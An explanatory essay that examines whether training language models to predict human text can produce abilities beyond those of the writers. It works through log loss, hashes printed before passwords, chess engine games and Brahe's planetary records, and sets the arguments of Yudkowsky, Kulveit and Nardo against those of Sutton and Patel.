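# Whether predicting the next word takes more intelligence than writing the text

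## What next-token prediction asks of a model and how it is scored

A large language model is a computer program that gives probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Before developers teach a system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to answer questions or write software, they train it to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Researchers disagree about whether this training can produce anything more capable than those people. Some think a program that learns to match human text can at best become as good as the humans who wrote it. Others think predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and sometimes a much harder one, so the training doesn't limit the program to human ability. The answer affects how far this kind of training might go and how much trust a model's statements deserve once it predicts people better than people can.

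### Training a base model

The text is first split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most common English words are single tokens, while rare words and text in other languages are split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

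Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's toy model, which has a vocabulary of only four tokens, gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A neural network computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

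At first, the model's weights and predictions are useless. Training runs the network over real text, compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next, calculates a penalty, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody has to label the data, since the text supplies the right answer at every step. Jurafsky and Martin liken the process to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, formalised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each try. In training too, whatever the model predicted, its next prediction starts from the true text. The result is a base model.

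A model needs more than grammar to lower the penalty over trillions of tokens. The textbook's examples include "The square root of 4 is", which takes some arithmetic to complete, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", which takes some literary history.

### Log loss, perplexity and top-1 accuracy

The penalty for each prediction is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in bits. Suppose a recipe reads "Add a pinch of salt and stir", and the model has seen "Add a pinch of". Its penalty for the next token depends on the probability it gave to "salt".

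| Token that came | Probability the model gave it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| salt | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| and | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| stir | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The average is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 4, so on these three tokens the model did as well as a predictor choosing among four equally likely options each time. The same figure comes out of the probability of the whole phrase, which is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64: the cube root of 64 is 4. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average log loss is

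$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and the perplexity is $2^L$. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would pay about 15.6 bits every time, for a perplexity of 50,000.

Log loss penalizes false confidence heavily. Suppose that after "Add a pinch of", recipe writers put "salt" half the time, "sugar" a quarter of the time and "pepper" a quarter of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits. A model that gives 0.9 to "salt" and 0.05 to each of the others averages about 2.2 bits, because half the time the next word is one to which it gave a probability of only 0.05. A predictor can average less than 1.5 bits only by using more of the page than those four words. For example, if the list of ingredients higher up has no sugar or pepper in it, "salt" is nearly certain.

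Top-1 accuracy, a cruder measure, is how often the token the predictor rated most likely is the one that came next. Both recipe models score 50 per cent on it, although one is clearly the better predictor. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) uses both measures to compare people with models, and points out that top-1 accuracy ignores most of the full set of probabilities that models are trained to produce.

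*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a model gets the lowest possible loss on its training text by matching the frequency with which each token followed each string of text. For a long string that occurs only once, this amounts to memorising what came next, which doesn't help the model predict new text. Models should therefore be judged on text they have not seen. Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin advise using it only to compare models that use the same tokens.

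### Predicting and writing

The cook who wrote that recipe needed only one suitable ingredient, and nutmeg might have worked too. The cook could write a bad recipe but couldn't be wrong about the next word, because the cook was the one choosing it. A predictor has to assign the right probabilities to salt, nutmeg, cayenne and anything else the cook might have chosen, and its score depends entirely on the probability it gave to the word the cook chose.

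*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a post by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, centres on this difference. In one example, someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Saying this takes no effort, but only a mind far beyond any that exists could hear the first three words and give "mongo" a 20 per cent chance of coming next. Yudkowsky says explicitly that GPT models were not at that level. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that text that is trivial to write can be almost impossible to predict.

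A model can also predict text well on average without being able to write well. *ReMiT*, a 2026 paper on training methods, criticizes the standard objective for giving every token position the same weight, whether the token is easy or pivotal to a piece of reasoning. A model could therefore earn a low average loss on a mathematical proof by predicting nearly all of it well, even if it missed the one step that took the mathematician a month to find.

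Using a predictor to write text takes one extra operation, called sampling. The computer draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats. The model then has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, which it never does while learning to predict.

A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens according to their predicted probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Near zero, the program always takes the most likely token,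 and the prose tends to be generic and repetitive. At temperature 1, there are so many unlikely tokens that the program draws one fairly often, which produces a strange sentence. The same base model can therefore look dull or erratic depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to how well the model predicts.

### Three questions that get run together

There is no obvious limit to how hard it would be to predict all text perfectly, or as nearly as the available information allows. The internet contains news stories, whose next sentence may depend on what happened in the world that day, and the results sections of scientific papers. It also contains hashes (scrambled values that are easy to compute from an input and very hard to reverse) printed before the passwords they came from. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who otherwise objected to much of Yudkowsky's post, agreed that in the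 limit the task has unlimited difficulty. But Kulveit argued that it is easy for a task to have this property. Predicting what the light-sensitive cells of a human retina will register next is just as hard in the limit, and having retinas doesn't make people geniuses.

It seems hard to deny that training still rewards a model for improving once it predicts as well as a person, even if its predictions remain imperfect, at least where the text contains a pattern that its writers missed. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter essay, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write up patients with a new disease they don't understand. Patients come in with a cough, some later develop a fever, and the doctors simply record it. If, say, half the patients get the fever and the doctors can't tell which half, predicting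 at even odds gives a loss of 1 bit per patient. If a pattern in the patients' histories allows predictions made with 90 per cent confidence that are right nine times in ten, the average loss falls to about 0.47 bits. Training therefore still favours a model that finds the pattern, even though no doctor has found it.

This leaves open what a real model learns. Every real model has a limited number of weights and limited computation for each token. Kulveit expects such a model to use its capacity where it reduces the loss most, and to use very little of it on working out why somebody said "mongo". Similarly, people would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, but that incentive has not given anybody the ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cautions that a training objective shapes a network without describing what goes on inside it,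 much as natural selection for reproduction shaped human brains that can do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction.

Much of the disagreement under Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* came from switching between these questions. Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit read this as an abstract comparison of two tasks and found it confused. Another commenter took it as a claim only about incentives, that the objective keeps favouring better prediction past the human level. Yudkowsky replied that he wrote the post to answer people who think imitating human text can't make a system smarter than the text.

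Yudkowsky holds that predicting a text can require everything its writer had to work out and more, so human ability is not a natural limit. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reports and rejects an opposing view, heard in small talk at a housewarming party, that a model of what humans wrote can acquire only what humans know and can do. Kulveit agrees with Yudkowsky that the task has no ceiling, but holds that we can infer little from its difficulty about what a model will learn, because that depends on the model's design, data and limits.

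### What developers add after prediction

Almost nobody uses a base model directly. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asked an early base model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it continued with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, since a page with one such request may well contain another, but it was useless as an answer.

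Developers address this with post-training, which the textbook describes in three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. This is still next-token prediction, but only the response tokens are scored. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and makes the better one more probable. The third stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model no longer has to match human text, so an attempt that no person would have written earns full reward if the answer is right. Many developers also add a stage before these three, called midtraining, which *ReMiT* describes as ordinary next-token prediction on selected material such as mathematics and code.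 *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is an open recipe for coding agents that starts with a base model and applies midtraining, tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in that order.

The later stages of training have grown a great deal. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up pure prediction to 2018–2023 and describes a shift since then towards large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the trade analysts SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would mean that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone.

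How to divide the credit is less clear than that suggests. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence from 2025 that common post-training methods mostly make a useful answer more likely on the first try, and do little to produce answers the base model couldn't already reach in many tries. That evidence may not apply to the much heavier reinforcement learning of 2026.

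The chatbots and agents of 2026 are base models with a great deal of post-training, so their achievements don't by themselves test a claim about prediction alone. AGI Friday makes a minor error on this point. To show how far next-token predictors have come, it uses the question of how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut through the middle. An old Llama model answered 3, and a modern model answered correctly. But the modern model has probably had far more post-training as well as better training in prediction, and the example doesn't show which made the difference.

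## The case that predicting text is harder than writing it

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023 to answer the intuitive claim that imitating humans requires no abilities that humans lack. Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* explains the reasoning behind this claim. A big enough network could predict the internet by modelling the people who wrote it. This would be wasteful, but it would work, so training would never reward a network for knowledge or abilities those people lacked. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it doesn't appear in the training text, and lacking it doesn't make a model's predictions of that text any worse.

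Even a perfect model of the writer isn't always enough to predict a text, because the predictor has only the text so far and the writer sometimes had much more information. Such a model wouldn't reveal the test result a doctor was copying down or the solution a puzzle setter began with.

### A hash printed before its password

A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. With a good hash function, the fastest known way to recover the input is to try inputs until one produces the same string. Yudkowsky's post uses the example of a page of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The post gives no figures, but some simple ones show why predicting that text is hard.

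Suppose a program picks a password at random from a list of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) equally likely candidates. It computes a 256-bit hash of the password and prints both. The predictor has the list and the hash function.

If the password comes first, the best a predictor can do is give each candidate a probability of $1/2^{20}$, for a loss of 20 bits. The password determines the hash, so a predictor that can compute the function then gives the right hash a probability of 1 and adds no further loss.

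Now print the hash first. A predictor with unlimited computation can hash every candidate in advance, so it knows that only $2^{20}$ of the $2^{256}$ conceivable hashes could appear. It pays 20 bits for the hash, about 19 of them on the first 20 digits, by which point usually only one or two candidates still fit. Once it has the whole hash it looks up the password and pays nothing for it. The total is the same as before, because the probability of the pair doesn't depend on the order in which the program prints it:

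$$p(\text{password})\,p(\text{hash}\mid\text{password}) = p(\text{hash})\,p(\text{password}\mid\text{hash})$$

A predictor that can't search the candidate passwords does much worse. It can only guess each binary digit of the hash at even odds, so its loss on the hash is 256 bits. It also can't use the finished hash to work out the password, which adds another 20 bits.

| Order on the page | Predictor | Loss on the password | Loss on the hash | Total |
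|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, then hash | Can compute the hash | 20 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Hash, then password | Has unlimited computation | 0 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Hash, then password | Can't search the candidates | 20 bits | 256 bits | 276 bits |

The writer computed one hash. To save those 256 bits, the predictor needs about a million hashes, which a laptop can compute in roughly a second. But a longer password makes the search harder, while the writer still computes only one hash. With $2^{128}$ candidates, all the computers on Earth together couldn't try every one.

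Modelling the writer doesn't help here, because even a perfect copy of the person who made the page can only compute hashes forwards, from password to hash, if it doesn't know which password that person picked.

### Why an imitator escapes the problem

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network succeeds if it fools the second. To produce a convincing line for the page of hashes, it can pick any password, compute the hash, and print the hash followed by the password. The line passes even if the second network checks the hash. There are a million acceptable lines, and making one requires computing a single hash, but predicting the actual line on the page requires finding one particular password.

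The imitator's task is easy because it chooses both the password and the hash. If it were given a stranger's hash and asked for the password, it would have to search for it. A language model is always in that position during training, since it predicts each token after text that somebody else chose.

A base model can't use the imitator's trick when it generates text, either, because it samples the hash one token at a time without first choosing a password. Unless it can search for a matching password, it will output a random-looking hash and then the wrong password.

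### Questions whose author began with the answer

Few web pages list hashes and passwords, but plenty of text gives a question and then an answer the author already knew. For example, a puzzle setter might write down 30 twelve-digit numbers, flip a coin for each to decide whether to pick it, and add up the picked numbers. The setter then prints all 30 numbers and the total, asks which numbers add up to it, and gives the solution underneath.

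The setter did at most 29 additions. A solver faces $2^{30}$ possible selections, about a billion, and almost certainly only one gives the right total. Even methods that are faster than trying them all take far more work than the setter did. When the solution appears in the text, a predictor that can't solve the puzzle has to give each number an even chance of being included, so its loss is 30 bits, compared with almost none for a predictor that can solve it.

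The difference in difficulty between setting a problem and solving it is often much smaller than this. A textbook author who wants a quadratic equation with tidy solutions can pick 3 and 7 and multiply out $(x-3)(x-7)$ to get $x^2 - 10x + 21 = 0$. A student needs slightly more thought to solve the equation than the author needed to write it, but no unusual talent. If the book gave the solutions before the equation, a predictor would only need to do the same multiplication as the author.

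Yudkowsky gives two more examples in his post. One is a list in which the product of two primes comes before the primes, so a model has to factor the product to predict them, while the writer only had to multiply. The other is text that people spent hours on, which a model must predict with a limited amount of computation per token.

### Reports of things the writer observed

In the puzzle, the predictor could have worked out the answer from the page with enough computation. But much other text reports what the writer found by going and looking, and that information isn't on the page.

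*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a hospital report that breaks off just before the level of ammonia in a patient's blood. The patient, three days into a stay, has become confused and started to shake. The doctor who wrote the report had the lab result, but a model predicting the next word has to estimate it from the symptoms. The model gives 70 per cent to "elevated", 20 per cent to "normal" and 10 per cent to everything else, and the next word turns out to be "normal". The model's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the word had been "elevated", and training strengthens whatever in the network favoured "normal".

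A good doctor who hadn't seen the lab result might predict it as well as the model, though. A task can be harder than writing the report and still be within human ability. Training rewards more than human ability only if the text contains a pattern that people have missed, as when doctors record the new disease without understanding it. AGI Friday describes a weak model that guesses a fever will follow the cough because the two words often appear near each other. To keep improving, a model eventually has to form a theory of the disease.

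*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another page of the supplement, gives an example from the history of astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but did not find the laws behind their motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data. A model that had read nothing written after 1601 could be asked to predict each position of Mars before Brahe wrote it down. It would score better the more accurately it predicted when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, even though Brahe could not explain the reversal.

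This is a better example than the ammonia, because earlier positions contain enough information to predict later ones, and the writer had missed the rule. But accurate predictions don't prove that a model has found the law, because training rewards any method that gets the positions right. Astronomers before Brahe roughly predicted the backward turns of Mars using circles that moved on other circles. A note to the same page of the supplement mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

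In a famous version of the argument, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*). Yudkowsky's post credits Sutskever with the same idea. But if a model can predict orbits fairly well without Newton's laws, "well" has to mean very accurately, or at least accurately across many situations where the shortcuts fail.

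The results section of a scientific paper is a harder test. As a commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarks, scientists wouldn't have needed to run the experiment if they could predict the result. Some results are still fairly predictable. Stanford University (2025) describes a project in which Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond to 476 treatments from earlier randomised experiments. For online survey experiments, its predictions were as accurate as those of human experts and correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. They were equally accurate for studies published after GPT-4's training, so memory of the papers can't explain the result. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of research in this area, goes further, saying that GPT-4 often anticipates the direction and relative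 size of effects more reliably than experts.

These experiments suit a language model unusually well because their outcomes are people's answers to questions, and the training text is full of people giving their opinions. A chemistry experiment wouldn't offer that advantage. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so its performance can't be credited to prediction alone. Still, a system that learned mostly from text could predict part of a results section about as well as specialists could.

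News stories pose the same problem. A reporter writing up an election knows who won, but a model predicting the word after "The winner was" has to forecast the result. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a founder whose AI forecaster turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Luck may explain part of a single trading record, and a purpose-built forecaster probably has more information than a base model reading half a news story. AGI Friday gives only about a 15 per cent chance that such systems will soon be wildly superhuman. But if they consistently beat the market, the news is more predictable than people's forecasts suggest, and a model can improve its next-word predictions by forecasting events better than people can.

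### Working out who is writing

A predictor has to infer who is writing, which the writer already knows, and the answer affects nearly every word. Suppose a comment on a health forum has reached "My father has", and the next word might be "hypertension" or the start of "high blood pressure". Say a doctor would write "hypertension" here 80 per cent of the time, and anybody else 10 per cent. If the predictor puts the chance that the writer is a doctor at 50 per cent, it gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.45, and its loss is 1.15 bits if that word comes next. If the writer used "contraindicated" two lines earlier, the predictor might put that chance at 95 per cent instead. It would then give "hypertension" a probability of about 0.77, and its loss would be 0.39 bits.

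In general, the ideal prediction is an average over every possible writer $w$, weighted by how likely it is that $w$ wrote the text so far:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_w p(w\mid\text{text})\;p(\text{next}\mid w,\text{text})$$

Yudkowsky thinks working out exactly who is speaking is noticeably harder mental work than speaking. If a text is equally likely to come from any of a million writers, a predictor that has an exact model of each and averages their predictions perfectly will have a total loss at most about 20 bits higher than if it knew the writer, however long the text is. But perfect averaging requires checking how well the text fits each of the million writers. A real model has to find shortcuts, and better shortcuts lower its loss.

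Yudkowsky also doubts that a good predictor would work by being able to become anybody and then choosing whom to become, just as someone who can predict how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't do it mainly by behaving like flint. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes a related conclusion from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, that something that could predict everything would be "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". In Janus's view, the most that a model could learn from a body of text depends on what all the text together implies about the world, rather than on the most capable person in it, although Janus grants that extracting this knowledge may not be easy.

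### Chess engines and the world behind the text

Nardo makes the same objection more simply in a post that was circulating by mid-March 2023. Nardo suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". Human writers are only the last step in the process that produces text. Whatever they saw, measured or copied also shaped it, so a model that predicted the internet perfectly would have to model those things too.

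Nardo's main example is chess. Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any person, and the internet contains many games that it played against itself. A model that can work out Stockfish's next move has a lower loss on those games than one that plays like a strong human. This is true even if the moves were typed in by someone who doesn't know the rules of chess.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives two senses in which a model could have learned chess in this way. In the first, some part of the network works as a chess engine. The second depends only on the moves the model predicts. A short program could prompt the model with a line announcing a complete game between two Stockfish engines, followed by the opening moves, then play the move the model predicts and repeat. If this program would play at Stockfish's level, the model has learned chess at that level.

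The chess example works even if predicting text is no harder than writing it, and even if a model can never exceed its sources, because some of those sources are better than people. The web also contains the output of calculators and telescopes, and stock prices, which the commenter who brought up results sections lists too. Predicting stock prices perfectly would take enormous ability, if it is possible at all. The point applies even to Nardo's virus. Today's text doesn't contain the next pandemic's genome, but it does contain the published genomes of earlier viruses, which nobody knew until a machine sequenced them.

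However, a chess engine can only provide superhuman examples of chess. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Go as evidence that training on human data doesn't prevent a program from surpassing humans. AlphaGo, which learned from many human games and from playing itself, beat the human world champion in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, passed the best players after three days. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that AlphaGo's victory was only suggestive, since it might have won by applying human-level skills more consistently. Neither program is a clean test of prediction, because both also learned from winning and losing.

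### What the argument establishes

Posts on the forum LessWrong still cite *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, including *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* in May 2026. Recent restatements of the argument tend to draw a modest conclusion. *AGI Friday* concludes that there is no clear ceiling on how smart a language model could get, but adds that this doesn't make language models smarter than humans. *If Anyone Builds It* leaves open whether language models in particular will learn enough to automate scientific progress.

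The argument covers only learning by prediction. McGoldrick (2026) points out in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* that a model also trained with reinforcement learning no longer learns only from existing text, so the claim Yudkowsky set out to answer doesn't apply to such a model. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had already called the question academic for this reason in 2024.

Some of the post's wording goes further than its examples. A critic in the comments objected that the title describes what GPTs are, while the examples only concern the task that developers train them on. The post also says that this task is harder than being an actual human. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that this would be false if it compared perfect prediction with perfect performance at the tasks humans evolved to solve. He endorsed a narrower reading, that predicting text perfectly is harder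 than doing what humans do as well as humans do it. The commenter who proposed that reading noted that practically every task can be done better than humans do it, including chess and computing the digits of pi.

What remains can be put exactly. A predictor's expected log loss has two parts:

$$\text{expected loss} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the true probabilities of the next token given the text so far, and $q$ is the predictor's. The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from getting the probabilities wrong, the only part that training can reduce. In the recipe example, the unavoidable loss was 1.5 bits and the overconfident model's extra loss was about 0.7 bits. For a hash printed before its password, the unavoidable loss is 20 bits, and the extra loss for a predictor that can't search is 256 bits.

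A predictor with the writer's abilities, and only the text so far to go on, can still reduce its extra loss by becoming more capable. The hash and the Stockfish games are examples, and Brahe's records show that this can happen even when no computer helped produce the text. Predicting human text can therefore take more than human ability. These examples don't show how much of a real model's loss comes from such text. A model could still stop improving at human level because it is too small or has too little computation for each token, but not simply because humans wrote its training text.

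## The case that predicting people yields only human ability

If training succeeds completely, a model's extra loss falls to zero and its probabilities are the true ones. Sampling from it at temperature 1 will then produce each possible text exactly as often as people would have written it, so on average its text will be as good as theirs and no better. This is the best argument for a ceiling at human ability, and it holds however the model works inside.

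### Matching the writers

In symbols, let $p$ be the true probabilities of each text, $q$ the model's, and $f$ any way of scoring a text, such as a teacher's mark, or 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. Then

$$q = p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]$$

Training even penalizes a model for doing better than the writers. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 40 per cent of the people who answer online get it right and everyone else says 10 cents, a model minimizes its average loss, at 0.97 bits, by giving the right answer a probability of 0.4 and 10 cents a probability of 0.6. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 is better at the puzzle, but its average loss is 2.05 bits, so training would push it back towards the human error rate.

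A nearly perfect model's sampled answers can be only slightly more or less accurate than the writers' answers. If the model's extra loss over a whole answer is $D$ bits, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between its share of right answers and the writers' share to $\sqrt{D \ln 2 / 2}$. For an extra loss of 0.01 bits, that is about 6 percentage points.

A prompt can raise the level of a model's answers by narrowing down who is writing. If a puzzle appears in a mathematics journal, the right answer becomes much more likely. But the model is then matching mathematicians, and there is a theorem that a model that exactly matches a mixture of experts can't outperform the best of them.

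The same reasoning applies to discoveries. If almost no one could write a valid proof of some conjecture, a model that predicts text perfectly will almost never produce one when it continues a page that begins "Proof". Training does not reward it for producing a proof that none of the writers knew.

### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, is in some ways more pessimistic. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that language models don't acquire what makes people capable, which is a model of the world that lets them predict what will happen. In his view, language models mimic people, so they "have the ability to predict what a person would say", but not what will happen.

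Sutton also objected that this kind of training doesn't define a right thing to say. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that earns reward, so a system can check what it has learned against the results. He thinks what a language model learns from text can't count as prior knowledge without such a check, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth.

Patel replied that predicting the next token and adjusting to the surprise is already predicting what happens. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action rather than the world's response to one. This is a fair description of a model generating text, but during training someone else has already written the token and the model has no influence over it. If the writer was recording a measurement, as Brahe was, predicting what the writer would say is nearly the same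 as predicting what will happen.

Sutton's argument is stronger when applied to a model's own actions. The training text contains a great deal about what happened after people did things, but very little about what would happen if this model did them. Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a user's unexpected reply doesn't change them. Patel pointed out that a model can still change its approach within a conversation, for example halfway through a maths problem. That is a kind of learning, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless something else stores it.

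A few days later, Patel (2025) tried to put Sutton's case as strongly as possible in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. One of his examples was a model trained on everything written up to 1900, which probably couldn't come up with relativity. This illustrates how hard it is to go beyond the training text, but it is a poor example of a ceiling at human ability, because Einstein was human. A model that perfectly matched the physicists of 1905 would occasionally write Einstein's paper, so a real model that never could would fall short of human ability.

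Sutton has since put more weight on the limited supply of human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, he called language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" but estimated that the fluent use of language is only 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. He said the models improved enormously by taking in the internet, but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. He called it a big mistake to try to overcome this limit with synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generates.

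Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, said that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone with synthetic data to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate, while a drone learning from its own flights wouldn't need the experts. Javed thinks an AI would also need its own experience to make a breakthrough like Einstein's, because it would have to find a way of looking at things that people don't have yet.

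Kepler's use of Brahe's records is at least a partial counterexample to the last claim. The supply of text limits what a model can learn from it, but text can contain discoveries that its writers missed, so that limit needn't be at the level of human ability.

### Human text as a starting point

Patel's main reply to Sutton was that learning from people and learning from results work well together. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If a problem has one acceptable solution, 50 tokens long, a program choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would find it about once in $10^{235}$ attempts, so it would never receive a reward. A base model that finds it once in a thousand attempts would be rewarded often enough to learn. Patel noted that models that began by learning from people had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad,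 and that nobody knew how to achieve this by reinforcement learning from scratch.

The Go programs support him up to a point, since starting from human games didn't stop AlphaGo from becoming superhuman. AlphaZero, a later program that started without human games, was better, but Patel notes that it also used much more computation. He concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at a large enough scale. He borrows an analogy from Sutskever, who compared training text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels.

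Sutton doesn't dispute this in principle. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to it and lose to methods that scale better. That is a prediction about researchers, and it could be right even if models have no ceiling. As for the Olympiad medals, Sutton regards mathematics as a special case, because a program can compute what follows from a set of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

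Patel also argues that next-token prediction is itself a form of reinforcement learning, in which each attempt is one token long and the reward is for predicting that token well. This is true, but the reward is for matching the writer. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model would get less reward for always giving the right answer than for matching the human error rate. Patel anticipates the objection that the reward doesn't track the truth, and accepts it. He thinks the important question is whether a model of people helps a system learn from results afterwards, and that whether to call it a world model is mostly a question of words. His reply is convincing about the systems companies build, but it doesn't change the limit on pure prediction, because in his account later training is what takes models past that limit.

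Sutton said that no animal learns from examples of the right behaviour. Patel responded with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, in which the hunt has too many steps for anyone to reason out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave another answer, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy says that AI developers are building "ghosts not animals". He argues that animals owe much of their ability to evolution and use reinforcement learning only for things like motor skills. Mowshowitz thinks people use it for intellectual tasks too, because that assumption helps him predict what they will do. These ideas may help explain why children learn so much from so little, but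 they can't show how far a program could get by predicting text.

### Sutskever's imagined wise person

In 2023, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever whether next-token prediction could only ever match human performance. Sutskever granted that it looked that way on the surface, since a system that learns to predict what people do seems able only to copy them. But he based his answer on his claim that good prediction requires understanding what lies behind the text, including people's thoughts, feelings, ideas and particular ways of doing things.

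Such a model could predict how a person's characteristics affect what they do. It could then predict what someone would do if they had a combination of characteristics that no real person has had, or had one characteristic to a greater degree than anyone has. So a user could ask what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

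The idea is most plausible when ability depends mainly on making fewer mistakes. Suppose the training text includes thousands of long sums by schoolchildren, who each get about one column in ten wrong. A child adding two 20-digit numbers would get the whole sum right only about 12 per cent of the time. A model that had learned the method separately from the mistakes could predict the work of a child who makes no mistakes, even though no such child appears in the text. Getting from those pages to algebra would be much harder, because they show what better addition would look like but contain no example of a better idea.

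Even if a model could work out what the imagined person would do, asking might not be enough to get that answer. People of ordinary ability write most documents about brilliant people, so when asked what a genius would do, a base model will most likely continue with an ordinary person's guess.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world whose only access to the world is its training text. The model takes a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists, and infers what most likely produced that text and what would come next. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, it wrote that "there is no single solution". This was a sensible prediction, since a paper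 with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution.

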